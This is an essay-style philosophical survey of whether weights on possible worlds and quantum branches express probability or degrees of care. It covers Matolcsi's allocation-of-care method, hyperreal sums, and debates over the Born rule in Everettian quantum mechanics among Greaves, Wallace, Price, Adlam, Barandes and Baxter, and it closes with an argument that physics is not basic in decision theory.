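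Garrabrant didn't reply to this, but he could have questioned how much the dispute would matter in practice. Once A occurs, neither group can affect the worlds where B occurred, so both will plan for worlds where A occurred. Their priors can also differ by only a limited number of bits. If the second group keeps preparing for results that don't happen, it will eventually prepare for the same results as the first group, under the policies it has already chosen. An experiment can therefore lead both groups to act alike without showing that either was mistaken. Kokotajlo's objection is still serious, because people who build a collider want to know which theory is true.

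### Care for many kinds of world

Matolcsi agrees with Garrabrant that no objective measure exists, but disagrees that we should care about worlds mainly for their simplicity. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he finds mathematical simplicity appealing, but not much more so than other qualities. He could rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give 1/2 of his concern to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next, and so on. He could also care most about improving the best worlds, or the worst. He thinks people settle on simplicity only because they have already learned that physics is simple, and that it would be more honest to start with broader concerns and then take the evidence into account.

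Matolcsi calls his approach Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. An agent who uses it divides her concern in fixed shares among many different weightings of worlds, which he calls distributions. She scores an action by how much good it does in each distribution, multiplies each score by that distribution's share, and adds the results. She also counts what other people do if their decisions are logically correlated with hers. He puts only about 0.1 per cent of his own concern on mathematically simple worlds.

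This small share ends up guiding almost everything he does, because he seems to live in an orderly world. People in orderly worlds can affect the simple worlds directly. To affect the most dramatic possible world from here, they would need some strange connection. For example, a god in that world might raise its heirs in places with simple physics, and let them help to run the dramatic world later. But the god might just as well choose places that are beautiful. Matolcsi sees caring about simple physics as equally peculiar in himself and in a god, so he uses 0.1 per cent again for the chance that influence over the other worlds runs through places like ours. He then multiplies by 1/4, because it is unnatural for the best way of influencing one thing to be through something unrelated. The influence he has on the other worlds is therefore

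99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4 ≈ 0.025%

compared with 0.1 per cent for the simple worlds. The other worlds' share of his total influence is 0.025/(0.1 + 0.025), or about 20 per cent.

Two further considerations reduce the weight he gives a dramatic world. He thinks he lives at an especially important time for the future of a world like ours, but this may give him no special influence over a dramatic one. He also has some idea of how to improve a simple world, but hardly any idea of what would please an inscrutable god.

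| | Simple worlds | Other worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Concern before observing anything | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Influence after observing an orderly world | 80% | 20% |
| After allowing for the importance of the present | 90% | 10% |
| After allowing for ignorance of how to help | 99% | 1% |

Matolcsi says he more or less made these numbers up, but they show how far concern and control can differ. Nearly all of his concern is for worlds he can hardly affect, and he acts almost as if only simple worlds mattered. In practice, the remaining 1 per cent perhaps gives him a reason to call his grandparents a little more often, but mostly it gives him a reason to become wiser and more virtuous, in case he ever finds himself in one of the other worlds.

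A commenter asked what kind of update this was, since Matolcsi doesn't assign probabilities to these worlds. Matolcsi replied that he follows one policy throughout. Someone who cares about worlds with dragons and worlds without them should get a sword if she has seen a lot of dragons, and otherwise not. Like the farmer who kept his original weights after reading the barometer, she acts on what she sees without changing what she cares about.

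The calculation partly answers Kokotajlo's charge that people choose values to fit the theory, because Matolcsi recovers ordinary conduct from values that hardly favour simple worlds. The starting figure of 0.1 per cent makes little difference, since using 1 per cent in both places would still leave the other worlds with about 20 per cent of his influence. But the result depends on his using the same number twice. Another commenter asked why the two quantities should be related, and Matolcsi links them only through how peculiar it is to value simple physics. If 10 per cent of the influence on other worlds ran through places like ours, the other worlds' share after the first step would be 96 per cent instead of 20, so his return to ordinary conduct depends heavily on a guess about gods and what they value.

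It also depends on limiting how much each distribution can count. A distribution with 2 per cent of his concern can never contribute more than 2 per cent, even if he learns that its worlds contain a hundred times as many stars as he thought. He agreed with a commenter that this limit is crucial. Without it, a distribution with enough inhabitants, such as one full of Boltzmann brains, could outweigh all the others. The limit also protects him from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should decide how we live. He gives existing religions about 1 in 10,000 of his influence, and the promise of heaven cannot increase that share.

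Matolcsi's method leads to distinctive conclusions about some kinds of evidence. Suppose a physical constant takes a million different values in a million equally real worlds. Under theory A, all of these worlds can support life, while under theory B, only one can, but B doesn't specify which. The theories seem equally plausible, and we know our world supports life. Under the self-indication assumption, B's probability falls to about one in a million, because A implies a million times as many inhabited worlds. Matolcsi thinks this is too extreme.

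He also cares about the average quality of life within each theory's worlds. In his example, if he can affect only inhabited worlds, the relevant shares are 10 parts for inhabited worlds under either theory, nearly all of which belong to A, 1 part for those under A alone, and 1 part for those under B alone. He would therefore bet on B as if its probability were 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent. If B had predicted the exact value that scientists then measured, he would bet on it as if it were almost certain.

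These answers seem sensible, but Matolcsi chose the shares himself. He judges the results by whether they sound right, and he claims no more than that. When he considers the obelisk race, he declines to care about obelisks, and he sees no obligation to make his values mathematically elegant. This flexibility lets him avoid bad results, but it could also let people with different intuitions justify quite different bets.

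### Adding everything up without a measure

*PSA* argues that a simplicity prior has strange consequences and depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, while caring weights make our probabilities depend too much on our preferences. It suggests doing without a measure. To find the probability of an outcome, an agent would count every occurrence of her present experience across all possible computations, then divide the number followed by that outcome by the total.

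These totals are infinite, and in the most familiar theory of infinite numbers, infinity plus one equals infinity. The post relies on *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives infinite sums more precise values. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities that follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If N is an infinite hyperreal number, then N + 1 is larger than N, and N/3 divided by N is exactly 1/3. Ord told the post's author that the familiar theory is useful but the wrong concept of infinity for this purpose.

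The main difficulty is that the result depends on the order in which we add up the occurrences of an experience. Suppose your present experience occurs infinitely many times, followed sometimes by a red light and sometimes by a green one, with infinitely many of each. If we list the occurrences in a repeating pattern of one red and two green, a third of them are red. If we alternate red and green, half are red. Both lists include every occurrence exactly once. Hyperreal numbers can give a precise total for each list, but they don't determine which list to use.

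Decision theorists have the same problem with some gambles. In the Pasadena game, you toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, you win 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and lose that amount when n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

which approaches about 0.69. But if we add the same terms in a different order, taking one gain and then two losses each time, the sum approaches about 0.35. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, propose evaluating such options by what all the admissible ways of building up the sum agree on. In the example of the coloured lights, the two lists disagree, so we would need a reason to exclude one of them.

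We could perhaps count events in physical space by starting at one point and moving outwards, but the worlds of a mathematical multiverse have no such arrangement. *PSA* suggests that the only principled order may be the one in which a universal Turing machine lists its programs, and presents this as a welcome way to recover some version of the simplicity prior. If we count all tapes of a given length and then let the length grow, a world with an L-bit program gets a share of 2^(−L). But the result again depends on the choice of machine, which is one of the problems the proposal was meant to avoid.

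The author acknowledges that the post's approach doesn't explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains, which could greatly outnumber ordinary observers in a simple count. A commenter objected that counting fails even for a biased quantum coin, which has two outcomes with unequal probabilities. The author replied that the sum covers whole mathematical structures, and that within a quantum world we would integrate over whatever measure quantum mechanics provides. The proposal would therefore still need a measure within each quantum world, even if it needed none between worlds.

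## Quantum branching, where every outcome happens

Quantum mechanics assigns weights to outcomes in a way that does not depend on a choice of programming language. On the many-worlds interpretation, all the outcomes happen. This makes it a good test of the caring reading, because someone who accepts many-worlds can know everything that will happen and still have to choose what to do.

### Branches and their weights

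Physicists describe an atom by its quantum state, which can combine alternatives that seem mutually exclusive. For example, an atom can have spin, a property loosely comparable to rotation, and its state can combine spin up with spin down. Each alternative has a number called an amplitude. According to the Born rule, the probability of observing an alternative is the square of its amplitude's size. If the amplitudes are about 0.894 for up and 0.447 for down, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. As long as nobody measures the atom, its state changes deterministically. Textbooks often add that a measurement makes the state collapse at random into one of the alternatives.

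In 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed leaving out the collapse. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (Wallace, 2026) explains the consequences using Schrödinger's cat, whose state combines being alive with being dead. An observer who looks at a living cat ends up having seen it alive, and one who looks at a dead cat ends up having seen it dead. If the same deterministic law applies when she looks at a cat in the combined state, she ends up in a combined state herself. In one part the cat is alive and she has seen it alive, and in the other it is dead and she has seen it dead. The air, the room and everyone she talks to soon become part of the combination. Through a process called decoherence, the two parts stop affecting each other noticeably, and each looks from the inside like an ordinary world. These parts are called branches, and the observer has a successor in each. The weight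 of a branch is its squared amplitude.

Wallace argues that we should accept this picture if we take current quantum mechanics at face value, because no known alternative reproduces anything like its full range of predictions. Many philosophers disagree, but we can test the caring reading just by supposing that Everett was right.

Suppose Alice is about to measure an atom with a weight of 0.8 on up and 0.2 on down. She can take a bet that pays $10 if the result is up and costs $20 if it is down. If only one result will happen, and she values money in proportion to the amount, the bet is worth

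0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $20 = $4

so she should take it. If Everett was right, one successor will certainly gain $10 and another will certainly lose $20. Alice can know this in advance, so there seems to be nothing for 0.8 to be the probability of, but she still has to accept or refuse the bet. On the caring reading, she can use the same calculation, with 0.8 and 0.2 measuring how much she cares about each successor.

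### Whether Alice can be uncertain

Alice would not need caring weights if she could be uncertain about the result after all. The philosopher Simon Saunders argued in 1998 that she can, because she should expect to see one result without knowing which. The only other possibilities are that she should expect to see nothing or to see both results. He rejected the first because having two successors is not the same as dying, and the second because her successors will not share a mind. In earlier work, Wallace argued similarly that Alice could be uncertain in this sense even if she knew everything about the quantum state and how it would change.

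In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2003) rejects this kind of uncertainty. She thinks Alice can be uncertain only about a fact Alice doesn't know. Alice knows that one successor will see up and the other down, and that she will be related to each as people ordinarily are to their later selves. Anyone who asks which result Alice will see wrongly assumes that she has only one successor. Greaves compares this to asking exactly where an electron is when it has no exact location. In her view, Alice should expect to see up and also expect to see down, but not expect to see both together.

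Each of Alice's successors can be uncertain which branch she is in until she looks at the result. We could argue that Alice should bet now as she would want to bet during that period of uncertainty, because she will learn nothing relevant in between. Greaves thinks this argument works but obscures the real reason for the bet, which is that Alice cares more about the up successor. Alice would favour that successor even if neither successor was ever unsure which branch she was in.

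Saunders and Wallace later tried to allow for uncertainty before the measurement by counting people differently. If a person is a whole life from birth to death, two people are already present before the measurement. They share everything up to that point, and each can wonder which of the two she is. Wallace now suggests there may be no fact about whether worlds split or only overlap at earlier times, since these could be two descriptions of the same reality. If so, it would be strange for the right bet to depend on which description Alice preferred.

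The philosopher Huw Price (2008) raises a different difficulty in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. Decision theory has never required people to experience the results of their choices. Someone on his deathbed can choose how to divide his estate, and may be uncertain how things will turn out, without expecting to see it. But Alice is certain how things will turn out in every branch. If she cares about what happens in all of them, it doesn't matter which one she imagines herself in.

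### The caring measure

Greaves proposes instead that decision theory can do without uncertainty. Her argument has five steps:

1. Alice knows that she will have a successor in every branch, so there is no relevant fact about her future that she doesn't know.
2. What matters in ordinary survival is that a later person continues one's mental life in the right way, as Parfit argued from his case of division. Each of Alice's successors does this.
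3. Alice therefore has the same reason to care about all her successors as anyone has to care about a single future self.
4. The states in Savage's theory can be branches that all exist, instead of possibilities of which only one is real. An act then assigns an outcome to each branch.
5. If Alice's preferences among such acts satisfy the usual axioms, we can represent them by a set of weights and a utility function. Since she is not uncertain about anything, the weights measure how much she cares about each successor.

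As with Savage's theorem, Alice's weights are unique only if each outcome has the same value in every branch. Even with that assumption, the axioms do not imply that her weights match the branch weights. She might care equally about all her successors, since they are equally real.

To follow such a rule, Alice would have to count them. But Wallace argues that there is not even an approximate fact about how many branches exist. A description at one scale may contain 100 branches, and a finer description 10,000. The proportions may also change, because one result can divide into more branches than the other as we add detail. The value of Alice's bet then depends on how finely we describe the results:

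| Rule | Concern for up | Concern for down | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch weight | 0.8 | 0.2 | $4 |
| Counting, 1 branch for each result | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$5 |
| Counting, 4 branches for up and 1 for down | 0.8 | 0.2 | $4 |
| Counting, 1 branch for up and 9 for down | 0.1 | 0.9 | −$17 |

Dividing a branch more finely does not change its total weight, so the branch-weight rule gives the same answer at every scale. This is a strong reason to prefer it to counting branches, but not a complete argument for it, because there may be other rules. David Albert, a philosopher of physics, has suggested caring about successors in proportion to how fat they are, because there is more of them. He didn't mean this seriously, and it could make Alice's plans inconsistent over time, since people get fatter and thinner. But requiring consistency with what we know about the quantum state doesn't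 rule it out.

### Deriving the Born rule from rationality

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to prove that rational agents must use the branch weights, and Wallace developed his proof. Both the uncertainty and the caring approaches can use this proof, which starts with two outcomes of equal weight.

Suppose an atom's spin has a weight of 0.5 on up and 0.5 on down. In one game, Alice's successor gets a prize if the result is up, and in another, if it is down. Price's *Probability in the Everett World* quotes Wallace's argument that Alice should be indifferent between the games. She cares only about the prize, so she will not object if we erase all trace of the spin result. Both games then lead to the same physical state, in which one branch has a prize and an equally weighted branch has none. If she is indifferent to the erasure and to which game produced the final state, she must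 care equally about the up and down branches.

The next stage reduces unequal weights to equal ones. We can link Alice's original atom to a second system so that the combined state has five alternatives, each with a weight of 0.2. Four go with up and one with down, so measuring the second system also reveals the atom's spin. By the argument for equal weights, Alice should give each of the five results a fifth of her concern, so up gets 4/5 and down gets 1/5. This covers only the indirect measurement, but if the method of measurement doesn't matter, the same must be true when she measures the atom directly. Deutsch and Wallace extend the argument to weights that we cannot divide into equal parts.

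The proof uses ordinary axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity (if Alice prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C), and two assumptions about quantum games. Physicality requires her to be indifferent between two descriptions of the same physical situation. Measurement Neutrality requires her to be indifferent between two ways of measuring the same thing if the starting state and the prizes are the same. Greaves regards Physicality as obvious and Measurement Neutrality as the weak point.

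In Everett's picture, a measurement is a physical process that produces successors, and different instruments can produce them in different patterns. Someone could therefore care how a reliable instrument works, which would be odd in a single world. Suppose Alice counts branches, and direct measurement produces one branch for each result. The bet is worth −$5 to her if she measures the atom directly, so she would refuse it, but $4 if she uses the second system, so she would take it. Wallace would say that she cannot really count branches. Greaves agrees, but points out that this is a reason to reject Alice's rule as incoherent, and does not make Measurement Neutrality obvious. Wallace also offered a substitute principle, Equivalence, under which results with equal weights must get equal probability or concern. Greaves finds it hard to justify this without first accepting the Born rule.

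Price also proposes a "Heretic", who knows the atom's true state but uses the weights of some other state. For the atom with equal weights, she might give 1/3 of her concern to up and 2/3 to down. She would then prefer the game with the prize on down, even if she knew that someone would erase the result. Her rule is odd because it makes her care twice as much about one prizewinner as about another in exactly the same physical state, based only on how each prize came about. Wallace's argument assumes that nobody reasonable has such a preference. That seems true of most people, but it is a claim about what they value, so the proof does not derive its conclusion from physics and consistency alone.

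Greaves concludes that we should accept the Born rule more or less as a basic principle of rational concern. On this view, the proof shows that the principle fits well with others, but it could not persuade someone who rejected the principle. She thinks the best argument for the rule is that it has no sensible alternative.

### Why weight should govern concern

Price asks what could make it reasonable to care less about someone because his branch has a low weight. In a single world, we disregard an unlikely misfortune because we are confident that nobody will suffer it. Alice cannot disregard the $20 loss for this reason, because she is certain that one of her successors will suffer it. She would need an equally good reason to care less about that successor, and it would have to be consistent with this certainty.

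Price illustrates the difference with a story about a swimmer who loses a leg to a shark. A hospital offers to copy his remaining leg and attach the copy, and he is willing to accept a small risk that the operation will go wrong. On the way there, he learns that the surgeons will actually copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Price would be much less happy to get a leg this way. He adds that learning the other ward was in a branch with very low weight wouldn't make him feel better.

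David Papineau had argued that Everettians are no worse off than anyone else in justifying the use of probabilities to guide choices. People want good results, not just a high probability of them, and nobody has given an agreed reason for letting probabilities guide our choices. If we can treat the link between probability and choice as basic in a single world, Papineau saw no reason not to do the same with branch weights. Price thinks the ordinary link needs no separate justification. We use probabilities to choose when we don't know what will happen, just as we use a map of rivers to find water. But this use of probability depends on uncertainty, which Alice doesn't have.

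Greaves compares the Born rule to self-interest. There may be no reason to care specially about the people who continue our mental lives except that self-interest consists in doing so, though evolution can explain why we have this concern. She similarly explains concern for branch weight by noting that creatures that neglected their high-weight successors have mostly died out in high-weight branches. But this explains only why the attitude is common when branches are measured by weight. As with the evolutionary defence of a simplicity prior, we have to accept the weighting before the explanation can support it. Greaves acknowledges that someone who doesn't care about weight could consistently be untroubled by dying out in high-weight branches.

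She also suggests that Alice can think of the up successor as having more of her future, though the up successor is no more real than the down one. This gives the weights an intuitive meaning. Price replies that a rule against knowingly harming people does not weaken because there is less of the victim.

### Fairness among successors

Even if weight matters, other things may matter too. Price compares Alice's decision to one that affects a group of people. When we add up weighted gains and losses, a large loss for one person can always be justified by small gains elsewhere. Alice's bet takes $20 from one successor to give $10 to the other. Many people object to such arrangements between separate people, and Price sees no reason why Alice could not object to this one.

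An Everettian could also break the ordinary axioms for the sake of fairness. Price imagines a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The dominance principle recommends the second will, because six children are better off and nobody is worse off. Many parents would still choose the first because it is fair. An Everettian might also mind unequal good luck less than unequal bad luck. She might buy a ticket in a quantum lottery because nearly all her successors would lose only a small amount and one would be certain to win the jackpot.

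In a 2007 discussion, Greaves replied that Alice's successors are all herself, whereas the parent's children are different people. She thinks this makes the bet more like an ordinary gamble than a problem of distributive justice. People do accept sacrifices in their own lives that they would not impose on others, such as working hard one year to enjoy the next. But the person who does the work also gets the benefit, while Alice's down successor will never receive the other successor's $10. Price rejects Greaves's reply for a more general reason. He argues that decision theory concerns whatever an agent cares about now, so whether the people affected are her later selves is relevant only if it matters to her.

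His examples do not provide a complete alternative to the weighted sum. If Alice adopted a strict rule against harming any successor, she could hardly do anything, because even crossing a road would leave a successor hit by a car in some branch with a tiny weight. To make the rule usable, she would have to ignore such low-weight branches, so weight would still matter. She could avoid this problem with a milder preference for equality, by taking the weighted sum and subtracting something for differences between successors.

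Greaves compares agents who rank states of the whole multiverse in any way they like to people in a single world who rank gambles arbitrarily. Such people may be consistent, but they violate the axioms of decision theory, and we are used to calling them irrational. Price thinks the comparison fails. In a single world, only one outcome of a gamble becomes real, so it would be strange to care about how all the outcomes compare. In Everett's picture they are all real, so someone who prefers an equal distribution cares about actual people. An axiom that excludes this preference therefore needs more support than its usefulness for ordinary gambles.

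### The evidence problem

The caring reading also has to explain how experiments could support quantum mechanics. Suppose Alice compares it with a rival theory that also implies branching. For each atom from a certain source, quantum mechanics assigns a weight of 0.8 to the outcome "up", while the rival assigns it 0.5. Alice starts with a credence of 1/2 in each theory, then measures ten atoms and records eight ups and two downs in a particular order.

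If the weights were ordinary probabilities, this record would have a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, under quantum mechanics and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, under the rival. The record would be about 6.9 times as likely under quantum mechanics, so Alice would raise her credence in quantum mechanics to about 0.87. But both theories imply that all 1,024 possible records occur, so learning only that her record occurs in some branch would not help Alice distinguish between them. And if 0.0067 is just how much she cared beforehand about the successor with this record, it is unclear why that number should affect her view of which theory is true.

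Albert objected in a 2010 chapter that the decision-theoretic approach answers the wrong question. Our main reason for believing quantum mechanics is that it explains the frequencies we observe. Deutsch, Wallace and Greaves instead suppose that the theory is true and ask how someone who believes it should bet. Even a perfect answer to that question would not explain why we have observed these frequencies.

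Greaves had recognised the problem in 2003 and given a partial answer. A standard argument for conditioning is that someone who revises her beliefs by any other rule will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens. If Alice uses her caring weights to set her odds for bets on a result, we can offer her a similar set of bets that loses in every branch. Greaves admitted that this argument does not work against an agent who denies that the results are relevant and never changes her credence in the theory.

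Greaves and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold published a fuller answer in 2010. They set out conditions on an agent's preferences among bets on repeated experiments, chosen to be reasonable whether only one result happens or all of them do. An agent who satisfies the conditions acts as if each result has a fixed but unknown weight. As the agent records more results, she acts more and more as if the weights match the frequencies she has seen. They concluded that frequencies can support claims about branch weights in the same way as claims about chances.

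We can apply the policy calculation we used for the farmer and his barometer. Suppose that before measuring the ten atoms, Alice decides how the successor with each record should bet on which theory is true. For the record with eight ups and two downs in the order above, a win if quantum mechanics is true counts for 0.5 × 0.0067 in her plan, and a loss if the rival is true counts for 0.5 × 0.00098. She should therefore want this successor to risk up to about $6.90 to win $1 on quantum mechanics. Ordinary conditioning gives the same odds, though Alice has used the weights only to measure her concern.

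However, the calculation assumes that Alice cares about each record according to the weight the true theory gives it. If she cared equally about all 1,024 records, each would get the same share of her concern under both theories, and she would want her successors to ignore their results when they bet. Whether the experiment counts as evidence would then depend on her values. Kokotajlo raised the same worry with his collider example. Greaves and Myrvold show that someone who treats branch weights like chances can learn from experiments like anyone else, but this may not satisfy Albert, who wants to know why the experiment tells us what is true.

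### Self-locating credence and later criticism

Another answer relies on the uncertainty successors have before they look at their results. Several writers, including Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll, argue that a successor's credence about which branch she is in should follow the Born rule. If so, the weights express belief after all, and her result could be evidence in the usual way.

The philosopher Emily Adlam has argued against this approach for more than a decade. *Against Self-Location* contends that rationality does not determine what credences someone should have when they know everything about the world except which of several observers they are. It adds that such credences, when used to guide action, only express the person's goals. This is close to the caring reading, but Adlam concludes that if these credences express only our goals, we cannot use them to confirm a theory.

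Adlam and the physicist and philosopher Jacob Barandes extend the criticism to all versions of Everett's interpretation in *Against Many Worlds* (2026). They compare branch weights to the fraction of red marbles in a jar. If 43 of 100 marbles are red, the fraction is 43 per cent, but this is not the probability of anything until someone draws a marble, and then only if the draw is suitably random. Similarly, we can't infer where a dart will land from the symmetry of a dartboard unless we know something about how people throw. In Everett's picture, nothing selects one branch, so they see no reason for its symmetries to guide anyone's credence.

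Adlam and Barandes also argue that we cannot defend the Born rule as a requirement of rationality. The natural reason to be rational in Wallace's sense is that you will then probably do better, but we cannot give this reason until we have shown that branch weights are probabilities. Some successors will also break every sensible rule and succeed anyway. They call these successors "Costanza agents", after a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld* who prospers by doing the opposite of what he thinks is right. Even bets designed to guarantee a loss will fail to produce one in some branches, for example because the bookmaker doesn't collect. We cannot dismiss these branches as improbable without assuming that branch weights are probabilities, which the argument was supposed to prove.

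Greaves has a partial defence, because she claims only that a rational person would care by weight, not that doing so will probably benefit Alice. But her argument for conditioning relies on losses in every branch. If some branches escape the loss, she must say that Alice has reason to care little about them, and so must again treat the Born rule as a basic principle.

Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, replies to Adlam and Barandes by adding the Born rule to the theory as a law. Before a measurement, Alice has several continuations, each of which will have one record. The law gives the probability that a future record is up, not the probability that an up record exists, which is 1. Baxter compares this to dealing four aces to four players. Someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has a 1/4 probability of getting it. Baxter acknowledges that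 the players are separate people before the deal, while Alice is one person before the measurement, but thinks the law can still apply to her. He proposes a new pronoun, "we-I", for talking about several futures that all belong to the speaker.

Adlam and Barandes objected that we cannot simply stipulate a new property of branches, since branches emerge from the underlying physics. It would be like deriving the existence of chairs from chemistry and then adding an axiom that chairs are yellow. Baxter answers that the quantum state already fixes the weights, and his law only interprets them as probabilities. He adds that theories with collapse also need a probability law, since having one actual result doesn't explain why its probability is 0.8.

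If we accept Baxter's law, the evidence problem becomes much easier. Adlam and Barandes say that only very rare branches contain the frequencies that the Born rule predicts, but this depends on whether we measure rarity by number or by weight. Among all possible records of 100 measurements, fewer than one in three million have between 75 and 85 ups. If each up has a weight of 0.8, those records have about 83 per cent of the total weight. An observer who finds 80 ups has therefore seen a result that is typical by weight, though very unusual by number. Baxter can use the weights as likelihoods because his law makes them probabilities of what observers will record.

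The law does not settle what those probabilities are in a way that would convince Adlam and Barandes, who think a probability requires a process that selects a result. But it shows that the caring reading leaves out expectation. On Baxter's view, someone who ignores the weights has the wrong expectations about her future records, while on Greaves's view she only cares about her successors in the wrong proportions.

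Other recent work looks for evidence that depends less on probability. *Incoherent?* (2025) argues that the theory can gain support before we have interpreted the weights, because quantum mechanics and decoherence together successfully predict that Saturn's moon Hyperion will move chaotically, as classical physics describes. This broadens the evidence, but Adlam and Barandes could reply that some branches contain records of Hyperion behaving differently, and ask why we should disregard them. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that the weights must matter to confirmation. If the existence of a branch containing an observation were enough to support Everett's theory, every anomaly in a low-weight branch would support it, and no observation could count against it.

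### Whether physics can settle what to care about

Deutsch compared his proof to deriving an "ought" from an "is", which philosophers have generally thought impossible. The proof doesn't quite do this, because it relies on Measurement Neutrality or a similar principle about what a reasonable person would care about. Heretic can know as much physics as Wallace and still reject that principle.

Physics guides concern much more here than it does for complete possible worlds. Unlike simplicity weights, branch weights don't depend on a choice of machine, and results such as Gleason's theorem show that, under suitable assumptions, no other weighting of quantum alternatives has the same properties. Two people who agree about an atom's state will agree about its branch weights even if their values are very different.

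They may still disagree about Alice's bet. One might say she should accept it because its weighted average payoff is $4, and the other that she should refuse it because it takes $20 from one successor to give $10 to another. If Baxter is right that the weights are also objective probabilities, they can agree about what to expect in the long run, but this does not settle whether the bet is fair to the successor who loses. More measurements could correct their estimate of the weight on up, say to 0.79, but could not establish how much inequality between successors is acceptable.

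## Whether physics is basic in decision theory

People who agree about all the physics of a quantum measurement can still disagree about whether to bet on it. In his 2010 comment, Nesov went further and concluded that physical reality is not fundamental in decision theory. He supported this mainly by comparing anticipation with hunger, but one can build a fuller argument from the ideas about control and concern that he and others were discussing.

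### The argument from other worlds

1. An agent can care about what happens in worlds whose laws of physics differ from ours.
2. Her decision procedure may also occur in some of those worlds.
3. The right choice for her depends on what follows from the procedure's output in every world she cares about.
4. A theory of choice must therefore cover worlds with different laws. Our physics enters the theory as information about what her choices lead to in worlds like ours, and does not provide its framework.

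Like the special-case argument about control, this argument relies on the idea that a decision is the output of a procedure that can run in several places. It doesn't imply that our physical laws depend on anyone's preferences, so someone who thinks electrons would have the same mass if nobody cared about them can accept every step.

In the same 2010 discussion, the LessWrong participant who used evolution to explain why we value worlds with our laws also made the much stronger claim that those laws are "merely a projection of our preference". He added that observations don't provide evidence and that reacting to one is only a way of following a plan. He insisted he was serious, but agreed that the idea was "quite absurd" when someone called it crazy.

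The numbered argument doesn't support this claim. If you came to care more about worlds with heavier electrons, laboratories here would still measure the same mass. At most, your new concern could give you a reason to act differently, and only if you could influence those worlds. Nesov avoids this mistake in his comment on anticipation by distinguishing anticipation from caring, though he admitted there that he had sometimes confused the two.

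### Two worlds with different laws

Suppose Clara's decision procedure runs in world A, which has our laws, and in world B, which has different laws. She gives A a weight of 0.7 and B 0.3. She cannot tell from what she has observed which world she is in, and she has to choose between two acts.

| | World A (weight 0.7) | World B (weight 0.3) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act X | +10 | −40 | −5 |
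| Act Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she counts only A, X is worth 10 and she chooses it. If she counts both worlds, X is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so she chooses Y. X would be the better act only if the weight on B were below 0.2.

Clara still needs physics to work out what X does under A's laws, which gives her the 10, and under B's laws, which gives her the −40. But she multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the laws are.

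The example works only if Clara can't tell the worlds apart. In most worlds with other laws, a creature running her procedure would presumably notice those laws. She could then follow the policy of choosing X on seeing A's laws and Y on seeing B's, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. An agent who counted only A would also choose X in A.

The disagreement returns if what happens in B depends on what Clara does when she sees A's laws. For example, the people of B might simulate a place with A's laws, let her procedure choose there, and suffer the loss of 40 if it chooses X. Or a predictor in B might work out what she would do in A and act on the answer, as Omega does in counterfactual mugging. The disagreement therefore requires much narrower conditions than the numbered argument implies.

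### How far the premises hold

The premise about caring is the easiest to defend. Garrabrant's character B hoped that creatures in the Game of Life would survive, although their universe was only a grid of cells. The argument requires only that an agent could have this attitude, because a general theory of choice should apply to such an agent too.

It is harder to say whether a decision procedure could occur under other laws. A program for adding numbers can run on silicon chips or brass gears, and people have built working computers out of Game of Life patterns. But a human decision depends on hormones, fatigue and many other bodily details, and it is unclear how much of this a different physics would have to reproduce for the same procedure to be running.

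Exact copies may not be necessary. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives $2 to each of the other 19 players, while defecting gives $5 to oneself, so each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. A player who cares only about her own money, and who treats her choice as evidence about the others' choices, should cooperate if each of the others is more likely to cooperate given that she does, by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

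Oesterheld applies this to agents in distant parts of reality. Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, but little suffering remains where you live. You can do 1 unit of good by your own standards, or 100 units by the standards of people elsewhere who also care about art and science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares mainly about art already has plenty of it around her and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If she thinks as you do, your decision to help with her goals makes it more likely that she helps with yours.

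This works only if each of you cares about what happens where the other lives, since no causal influence passes between you. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any sufficiently large reality with many agents, including a single infinite space. His proposal supports the idea that a decision can matter far away, but someone who thinks our laws of physics hold everywhere could accept it.

Even if the right choice depends on every world that matters, the question of how to combine those worlds remains open. In another LessWrong exchange, one person argued that someone who saves humanity saves eight billion people in each of the infinitely many worlds where her decision algorithm runs. A second person found this discouraging, because some humans would then survive elsewhere whatever he did. He compared his reaction to spending far more to save the last fifty pandas than to save fifty out of 100,000.

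If Clara feels this way, she cannot value each world separately. Suppose the loss in B is the death of its last pandas, and she minds this less because pandas survive in A. She might then value the loss at −15 instead of −40, which would make X worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 and reverse her choice. But she would still have to consider both worlds, so her attitude changes the total without restoring our physics as the framework for her decision.

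### Whether reality supplies the weights

One objection is that Clara is not free to choose the weights. In the discussion containing the projection remark, an opponent argued that the symmetries of a mathematical structure can single out one natural measure on its contents. His example was the squared-amplitude measure in quantum mechanics, which gives the branch weights. He thought such a measure was part of the structure, whether or not anyone cared about it.

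This may be right within a single world. Clara's +10 in A could be the average of +20 on some branches and 0 on others, with each group weighted 0.5. Different branch weights would give a different average. But the branch weights don't determine how she should weigh A against B, especially if B is a grid of cells with no amplitudes. She would need a measure that covered both structures, and the simplicity weighting usually proposed for this depends on which machine is used to define simplicity.

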